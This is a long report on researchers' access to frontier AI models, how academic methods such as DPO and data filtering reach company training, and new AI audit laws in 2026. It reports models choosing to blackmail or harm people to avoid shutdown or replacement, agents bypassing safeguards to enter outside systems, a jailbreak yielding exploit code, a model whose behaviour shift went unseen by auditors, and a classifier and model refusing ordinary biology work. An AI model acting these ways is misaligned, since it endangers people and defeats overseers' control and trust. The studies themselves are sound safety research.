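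That is low, which makes one of the study's more striking results uncertain. Lavinda reports that eight or nine of the ten programmes did not establish a clear path from award to use, but that total includes cases marked only as possible or unclear. One pass found a definite mismatch in a single programme, Anthropic's team plan for scientists, and the other found none. The figures for duration and use are firmer because both passes produced the same totals, although two passes that rely on similar models could make the same mistake.

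The study also includes a case from Lavinda's own experience. After receiving a workspace with 25 seats, Lavinda asked the university whether supervised students could use it with public or unrestricted information. Under university policy, staff were supposed to contact the IT department before acquiring even a free AI tool. The system issued a ticket, but Lavinda had received no substantive answer 18 days later and still had none when the study came out.

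Eighteen days is not a very long wait in September, when the academic year begins, and someone may have been working on the request. Lavinda, a participant, supplied the date of the request from memory or private records and withheld the original documents to avoid identifying the site. The case shows how a researcher can follow the rules and still get stuck, but not how often this happens.

A researcher who completes every step may still have little more than black-box access. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that many developers let customers fine-tune models through their online services, but that researchers often could not get the base model, the version before post-training, or examine the filters around the finished model.

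### Who owns the results of a joint project

A joint project can give academics much deeper access, because the company contributes its data and computers. The two sides must first agree who will own the results and what the academics may publish. Bergemann and colleagues, two of them at Yale and one at eBay, describe a project begun in spring 2024 by a university team that wanted to train an AI negotiator on millions of real bargaining transcripts from a large online marketplace. Lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts over several months before the research could begin. The first draft would have given the company all results, software and methods from the project, including parts that contained none of its data.

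The researchers eventually proposed dividing ownership by whether an item incorporates the company's private data, and in May 2026 they published this rule as a template for other projects. Designs, training code, tests and untrained models do not, so the university owns and publishes them. Models trained on the private data belong to the company, though the academics may use them to run tests and report findings. If a project fine-tunes a public model on private data, the original stays public and the company owns the new version. Bergemann and colleagues call the two categories "pre-training" and "post-training", which is confusing because these terms usually refer to stages of model development.

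The template also limits the company's control over publication. In the original agreement, the company had 30 days to check a paper for private information included by accident, and could ask for a delay of up to 90 days if the work contained something it might patent. It could not block publication by declaring the methods confidential.

The rule would let academics studying sycophancy work with OpenAI to train several versions of a model, each with a different reward signal based on users' clicks. They could publish their training code, their tests and the rate of flattery in each version. OpenAI would keep the trained models, so other universities could repeat the tests on their own models but could not check the original results directly.

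OpenAI might well refuse such a deal. Frontier developers compete on how well they train models, whereas an online marketplace earns its money from trade between its users and can publish training code without much harm to its business. Bergemann and colleagues argue that technology companies already follow the rule with their own staff. They cite DeepMind's AlphaGo, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3, whose makers published the designs and kept the trained weights. Those examples are several years old, and by 2025 neither Google nor OpenAI scored any points on the transparency index for basic model information. The template is also based on only one negotiation. It looks useful for companies that want to apply AI to their own records, but there is little reason yet to think frontier developers would accept it.

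### When access disappears

Researchers with an account, a grant and their university's approval can still suddenly lose access to a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5, the US government placed both under export controls. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that this included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

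The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It said the technique had only given access to routine defensive work that Fable's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

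The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. A researcher who started a study at launch would have had three days of data, then a 19-day gap. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American researchers could have continued while foreign students in the same laboratory lost access.

The model also came back slightly different because Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers could not safely combine results from before and after the suspension without checking for the classifier's effects. They knew about this change, but they do not always know what has changed when companies update their models.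 Biology work also remained difficult. A few days after the model's return, mattsbiodefense (2026) wrote in *Five Things* that Fable would not help with anything related to biology, including interpreting data from NMR spectroscopy, a common laboratory method for studying molecules. This is one user's experience, but interpreting such data is fairly ordinary scientific work.

A safe harbour from Anthropic would not have prevented any of this, since the order came from the government. The episode may discourage people from reporting flaws, because one team's report led to every user losing access to the model. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes a wider concern that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Sobhan reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

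*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that such episodes are pushing businesses and governments to look for AI that nobody else can switch off. Academics can get some of that security by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, which lets them repeat an experiment on the same weights years later. However, they can't use that copy to find out how Fable behaves.

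## How academics still influence training

Academics can influence the people who choose the data and rewards for a company's next model, though they can't make those choices themselves. They can publish a method that companies adopt. They can also run training experiments on models whose training data and methods are fully public, and try to persuade companies with the results. Some routes are more direct, such as working with a company or joining one.

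### From a published method to a production model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Stanford University, proposed a simpler way to train a model on human preferences. Companies adopted the method, known as DPO.

The standard method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two main steps. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to score the language model's new answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This involves running several models at once, and the process is often unstable. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the new answers. It trains directly on the pairs that people compared, by minimising this loss:

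loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the answer people preferred and y₋ is the one they rejected. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely training has made the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The difference between them is the model's margin in favour of the preferred answer.

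β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With a large β, a small change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss, so the model stays close. The logistic function σ turns the result into the predicted probability that people prefer y₊. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that prediction is close to 1.

Before training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) ≈ 0.14, the predicted probability is 0.53 and the loss is 0.63. Moving further in the same direction can still reduce the loss a lot.

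DPO can do without a reward model because of a cancellation. For any reward r, the best model that RLHF could reach has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it takes a great deal of computation. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x). But the Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of human preferences, uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, leaving the expression inside the loss.

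Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of a model's text better than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and did at least as well at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

In 2024, Meta reported using DPO to train its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, used the method for Olmo 3 in 2025. By March of that year, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) had reviewed the method's many variants.

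Its place at the frontier is less clear now. Companies have put more effort into reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes training one model for capabilities and another for safety, both with reinforcement learning, and then distilling the two into a single model.

DPO also gave its inventors no say over what companies trained their models to do. The method teaches whatever preference is in the training pairs. If raters prefer flattering answers, as voters on Chatbot Arena did, DPO will train a model to flatter.

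Secrecy makes this kind of influence hard to trace. DPO and RLHF are designed to reach the same optimum, so an outsider can't tell from a model's answers which one the developer used. The clearest reports of DPO being used come from developers that release their models' weights. A company may try an academic method, drop it and never mention the result.

Data filtering shows the same problem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data, but none had given precise details. The filtering passage in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, more than a year later, gives no amounts either.

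### What fully open models make possible

A fully open model is released with its training data and code as well as its weights, and usually with checkpoints. Examples include Olmo 3 and Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025 with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest version took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

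Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its work from the first day, while most open projects publish only when the model is finished. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes how people propose changes to Marin on GitHub and review one another's code, as programmers do on open-source software. An earlier project, BigScience, brought together more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries to build the BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer.

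Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) give a strict test of openness in *Project Greenhouse*. They represent training as a network that links each dataset or set of weights to whatever was computed from it. A model is fully open only if everything upstream of it is public, so a model built on someone else's weights fails if the data used to train those weights are secret. They stop tracing at widely used public datasets because nobody could trace web text back to every author. Their group at the University of Waterloo met this standard with a handful of GPUs, but only for a model that ranks search results.

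A researcher who has only a model's weights can add training at the end. But to learn how the model would have behaved if certain documents had been left out of its training, the researcher has to retrain it without them, which requires the original data. Checkpoints reduce the compute needed for such comparisons, because several versions can branch from one partly trained model.

Fully open projects also publish what didn't work, which companies rarely do. For *daVinci-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and reported more than 200 controlled comparisons of data and methods, including failures. They argue that even well-funded academic projects like OLMo struggle to run this many because they lack computing power and have trouble keeping key staff.

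### Two experiments with pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data would keep the model from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of public data. The comparison model trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 terms drawn from papers on risky biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9% from the final phase. Other text replaced the removed documents, so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

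The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. They first removed 405 of the 1,273 multiple-choice questions because three other models could answer them correctly from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder format that did not show the options, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, and guessing would give 25%. The average on general tests barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

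The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times as much as safeguards added in post-training could withstand. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and every defence failed when the researchers combined such prompts with further training.

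This work was only partly academic. The non-profit EleutherAI ran it with a research group at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The cloud company CoreWeave donated GPUs for developing the filters, and the pretraining runs took place under a $476,000 computing contract.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the descriptions of AI in the training data. Training data include many accounts of AI systems that deceive or escape their makers, in sources from science fiction to safety research. The researchers suspected that a model might learn from these accounts how an AI is supposed to behave. They pretrained models of the same size and design as those in *Deep Ignorance* and used that paper's unfiltered model as their baseline, which saved them a full training run.

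The researchers trained one new model on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AIs faced a dilemma and chose either well or badly. They then gave all four models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, and measured how often each model chose the misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios, basing some on articles about AI safety and others on a textbook.

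| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios, so the drop from 45% to 9% might only reflect training on similar cases. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% in the textbook scenarios, which had no matching documents. All the scenarios had the same simple format, though, and the team had the resources for only one training run for each kind of data.

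All four models then went through the same post-training, which included the DPO recipe from Olmo 3. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the one with good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the unfiltered one, which suggests that bad examples don't always make models worse. The good examples also lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

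Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, led the study, with authors from Cambridge, Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Much of the computing ran on Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol that serves British research organisations.

### Whether small-model results hold at the frontier

Each full run in these two studies used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 30,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can try to predict whether an effect would hold at that scale by training models of several sizes and checking whether the effect grows or shrinks as the models get larger.

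*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an encouraging trend: filtering out individual tokens removed dangerous knowledge more effectively as models grew, although the paper recommends tests beyond 7 billion parameters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It studies filters meant to improve a model's general quality and finds that the best filter changes with scale, until using no filter at all can work best. One theory it discusses is that a sufficiently capable model can learn to represent the noise in its data, so cleaning the data brings no benefit. These findings are compatible, but they suggest that a safety filter could reduce a large model's general ability more than a small one's.

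Some effects don't appear in small models. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), training on documents about how to behave had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters, regardless of the number of documents, but did affect models with 12 billion or more. A group that could afford only the smallest model would have concluded that the method doesn't work. Tice and colleagues had a related problem because their models could not handle long tasks or use tools. The researchers could ask the models what an AI should do, but could not observe whether they would attempt sabotage.

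Post-training may also erase an effect. OpenAI tested this in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, using the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three to reason, without any safety training.

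On the original two-option questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar scores. When the models acted as agents, the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI cautioned that it had tried only one kind of document and that 340 million tokens might have been too few.

Baines and colleagues found that the effect can be fragile even without much post-training. They invented a shipping business with a charter of rules and trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about it. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two goals conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured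 profit cut this to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so an auditor who only talked to them could easily have missed the difference.

Anthropic got better results with Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. In one test, an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic now uses documents like these to train Claude.

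The best explanation for the different results may be the training that followed the documents. Anthropic's later training taught the same values, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Baines and colleagues also found that documents helped most when later training fully demonstrated the behaviour. However, they warned that their methods may not match what companies do, because so little of it is public.

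Filtering out knowledge probably transfers better to large models than shaping behaviour does. A few examples in later training can change how a model behaves, but later training can't easily supply thousands of missing facts unless someone puts them in the data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect a similar distinction, since other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. Nobody has publicly tested this on frontier models.

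A small-model result is a good reason for a company to run a larger test, but it is weak evidence of what that test will show. *Alignment Pretraining* had this kind of influence. OpenAI named the paper and used its data within about two months.

The paper's influence on Anthropic is harder to establish. Geodesic Research says that frontier companies now use its techniques in production, and gives Anthropic as the example. But Kutasov and colleagues compare their method to earlier work at Anthropic and date the improvement in Claude's behaviour to Opus 4.5, the model that had written the test scenarios for *Alignment Pretraining*. Anthropic may well have been using similar methods before the paper came out. O'Brien and colleagues had also borrowed from Anthropic in 2025, when they tried its technique of training on invented documents without much success.

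### Working with a company or joining one

Ideas often reach companies through personal connections. Tomek Korbak helped write *Deep Ignorance* while at the UK AI Security Institute, later led the OpenAI test of *Alignment Pretraining*, and now advises Geodesic. Kyle O'Brien led the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* at EleutherAI and then co-wrote *Alignment Pretraining* at Geodesic, and OpenAI thanked him for comments on its test. Geodesic's other advisers work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They tell Geodesic what worries their colleagues and how to design an experiment that a company will want to repeat.

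Fellowships offer a closer but temporary connection. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) describes a project led by two members of the Anthropic Fellows Program with three of the company's researchers. They trained models on documents explaining a set of rules and the reasons for them, then fine-tuned the models on conversations that followed the rules. In tests where a model could harm people to avoid being replaced, this reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. But ordinary fine-tuning did about as well on one of the models when it included enough examples of careful reasoning.

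The fellows ran these experiments on open-weight models and published their code, so others can check the work without access to Claude. Three days later, *Teaching Claude Why* described using a similar approach on Claude, and all three of the fellows' Anthropic co-authors had worked on it. A fellow's findings can therefore quickly reach the people who train the production model.

A joint appointment lets a researcher keep a university post while working elsewhere. Yann LeCun was a professor at New York University while leading AI research at Meta. *Deep Ignorance* had two authors who worked at both Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. A researcher who has seen how a company works can choose better questions, but can't put the company's confidential information into a student's thesis.

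Joining a company full time usually means better access and more money. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But access varies within companies, and some employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics do.

Employees also have less control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. This is one anonymous account, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published unflattering results about their own models, including some of those above, but outsiders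 can't tell how many studies were never started.

Non-profits offer a compromise, but they depend on a few donors. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, has agreed to fund Geodesic and is Transformer's main funder. Geodesic says it stayed independent so that it could publish every detail of its work. It points out that *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't include enough detail for others to repeat the research.

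Geodesic is independent, but companies still influence which questions it studies. The group is moving from full pretraining runs to midtraining, roughly the last tenth of pretraining. It found that midtraining could achieve most of the effect, and frontier companies told it that they could adopt such changes more easily because they wouldn't have to train a model from scratch.

Midtraining also takes much less compute. Geodesic now works mostly with an open-weight model that uses 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters on each token. Training it on 340 million tokens, as many as OpenAI used, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Four GPUs with enough memory could do that in about four hours. The reinforcement learning needed to test whether the effect lasts would take far longer. The shift to midtraining makes Geodesic's work more likely to reach a production model, but it leaves fewer outsiders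 studying what models learn in the first nine-tenths of pretraining.

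## How third-party auditing grew and which laws now require it

Outsiders who can't take part in training a model can still test the finished model. Long before language models existed, social scientists used the same approach to study employers and landlords who wouldn't explain their decisions.

### From invented job applicants to invited testers

In an audit study of discrimination, researchers approach many employers or landlords with applicants who differ in one respect, and compare the responses. In a well-known study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans, such as Emily, got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. Because the researchers had assigned the names at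 random, they could attribute the gap to the names. They did not need the employers' permission or access to their files.

In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the same approach on online platforms, for instance with programs that pose as users. This allowed much larger studies but often broke the platforms' terms of use, as safety tests later broke AI companies' terms. *Gender Shades* (2018) applied outside testing to commercial AI, comparing how three companies' face-analysis products performed on people with lighter and darker skin.

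In all these studies, the researchers chose their own targets without input from the companies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, the largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the auditors get inside access. The first reports came out in late 2024, most of them from big accounting firms. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the new Illinois law on AI audits as part of the same trend, in which governments want proof that a company's safety measures work and no longer accept the company's description alone.

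Outside testing of language models before release began by invitation. OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts access to GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023. A team from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The team couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't have the final version, but it tested early enough that a bad result could have delayed the release. The testers depended on OpenAI to invite them back.

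Governments joined in November 2023, when the UK and the US each announced an AI Safety Institute. Governments could add public money and expertise in areas such as weapons and national security, where much of the knowledge is secret. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the US one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both relied on voluntary agreements, so a company could still decline testing.

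### Who audits now and who pays

The Alignment Research Center's testing team became a separate non-profit, METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research specialises in tests for deception. SecureBio, another non-profit, tests for biological risks, and Irregular, a start-up, tests models' hacking skills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use outside evaluations when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

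Few of these groups carry out audits as Brundage and colleagues define them. They mostly measure what a model can do and seldom check a company's records against its promises. Accounting firms have long experience of checking records but have done little public work on frontier models.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes. METR has relied on donations and has a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. METR did this using a model from the same family as the attackers. An academic group doing the same investigation would probably have needed OpenAI's credits too.

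University groups invented most of these methods and still run many black-box tests. They are less prominent in pre-release testing, where an evaluator may get only days or weeks with a model and have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Those conditions suit a specialist organisation with full-time staff better than a group of PhD students who need to publish. Academics more often take part through joint appointments, and *Deep Ignorance* has two authors who did so.

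### Why demand rose in 2026

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI works on standards for audits and argues that every frontier developer should undergo them, but it doesn't audit companies itself. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper he and colleagues published that month, proposed assurance levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Fortune reported at the launch that AVERI had raised $7.5 million.

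Over the summer, several AI agents did things their makers had not intended. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that OpenAI's agents bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity testing and entered outside computer systems. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". MLex adds that policymakers became less willing to let companies assess their own safety.

The incidents strengthened the case for audits, but they can't explain all the new laws. California's State Assembly had passed a bill on AI auditors by 62 votes to 4 in June 2025, and Virginia's governor approved a study of the subject in April 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required annual third-party audits from January 2026, according to the summary on the legislation tracker LegiPlex.

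Some companies had also changed their position by then. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but it and Anthropic both backed the audit laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies promised at the White House to hire external auditors.

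### What the laws and the accord require

Only one of the four state laws obliges an AI company to undergo an audit.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What outsiders check | What becomes public | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and reports | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 |
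| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it and have models with "systemic risk" | The risks of each model, with exceptions | A summary of the company's own report | Enforcement from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for older ones |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise only | Whether internal controls work | No publication deadline | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Nothing yet | Criteria for approving auditors | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
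| California AB 1405 | AI auditors and a state agency | Nothing yet | A register of auditors | Register due by 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | Nothing yet | A report to legislators | Report due by 1 November 2026 |

#### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already required large developers to report on safety, but Illinois was the first state to require them to hire an outside auditor.

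Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with these and related duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

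The company writes the framework itself, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company whose thresholds are too lax. The subject matter is also limited to catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would almost certainly fall outside this definition, so an auditor would have no duty to ask which reward signals had caused it.

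The compute threshold may also leave out many models. The act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but most Claude models released in 2026 still used less. One model above the threshold is enough to bring a company under the law, and Mythos or Fable may well qualify, but the company's framework has to cover only the models above it. If companies keep learning to train better models with less compute, more capable models will fall below the threshold.

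The company must give auditors everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the act. It may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

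The company publishes the report after making the redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials are also entitled only to the redacted report, but if they obtain a full copy by some other route, the act exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the unredacted report on request.

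The penalties are small for companies of this size, which would probably worry more about bad publicity than the fine. A version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general could sue.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that offer general-purpose models. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 is a voluntary way to meet them. Meta declined to sign it. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, a category that the AI Act presumes to begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. According to Hill's *EU publishes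 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code's main clause on outsiders, which commits companies to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models in addition to their own tests. Companies must describe these evaluations in a report they submit before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and they publish a summary of it.

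The Future of Life Institute (2025) sets out two exceptions in its comparison of company practices. A company may skip external evaluation if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it makes reasonable efforts to find evaluators and fails. The first exception seems sensible for a minor update. The second excuses companies when outside scrutiny is scarcest, and it gives them little reason to help more evaluators enter the field.

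Evaluators who do take part should get unusually deep access to the model. According to the institute's summary of the code, this includes the model's internal activity, its step-by-step reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. This is close to white-box access. Illinois gives auditors stronger outside-the-box access, because they can read company documents and assess internal controls. An auditor checking a company's safety claims would want both kinds of access.

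#### California and Virginia

California's two laws regulate auditors but let companies decide whether to hire one. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly states that no developer has to use one. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law. The auditor gives its report to the company.

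SB 813 lists academic institutions among the bodies that can be AI auditors, so a university could apply for approval. Academics usually test a model through its answers, which would presumably not require registration because it doesn't assess a company's internal controls. A university might have more trouble carrying out the Illinois audits, because its endowment could easily include shares in Google's parent company, which looks like a financial interest.

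Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible. If the commission recommends one, it must also consider licensing. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) records the governor's approval on 8 April and an effective date of 1 July. The study's budget is $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

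Fathom (2026), a group that promotes verification organisations, called the act landmark legislation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the act told the commission to "recommend legislation" to license auditors, but the act's text allows the commission to recommend nothing.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies made four commitments:

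- to set up "robust internal controls"
- to check those controls internally
- to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work
- to have a committee of the board review the findings of the internal and external auditors

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. But according to the accord's text, turning the steps into law may "make sense" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

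The accord goes further in one important way than the promises on outside testing that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023. An auditor who assesses internal controls has to examine how the company works, and can't do that just by prompting a model.

The accord had no deadlines until December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) describes the dates that the six companies then agreed with a White House task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire its external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

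The order of these steps is a little odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. This could work well if the auditor helps make the standards stricter. But the first audits could also measure each company against standards it chose in January for its own convenience, which would make the six results hard to compare.

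### The argument over mandatory audits

A company that arranges its own audit can choose the auditor, scope and timing, and can cancel if the results look bad. A legal requirement at least removes the option of having no audit. According to the legislative analysis of AB 1405, which CalMatters reproduces, mandatory audits also stop companies from gaining an advantage by skimping on safety. They create records that a court can use after an accident, and let a state draw on expertise its own staff lack.

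Supporters often compare AI audits to financial ones. The head of the Transparency Coalition told legislators at a hearing on AB 1405 that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. In its article on the three states, the group cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out, as evidence that auditors have a strong reason to be honest. But Andersen had the same reason when it approved the books.

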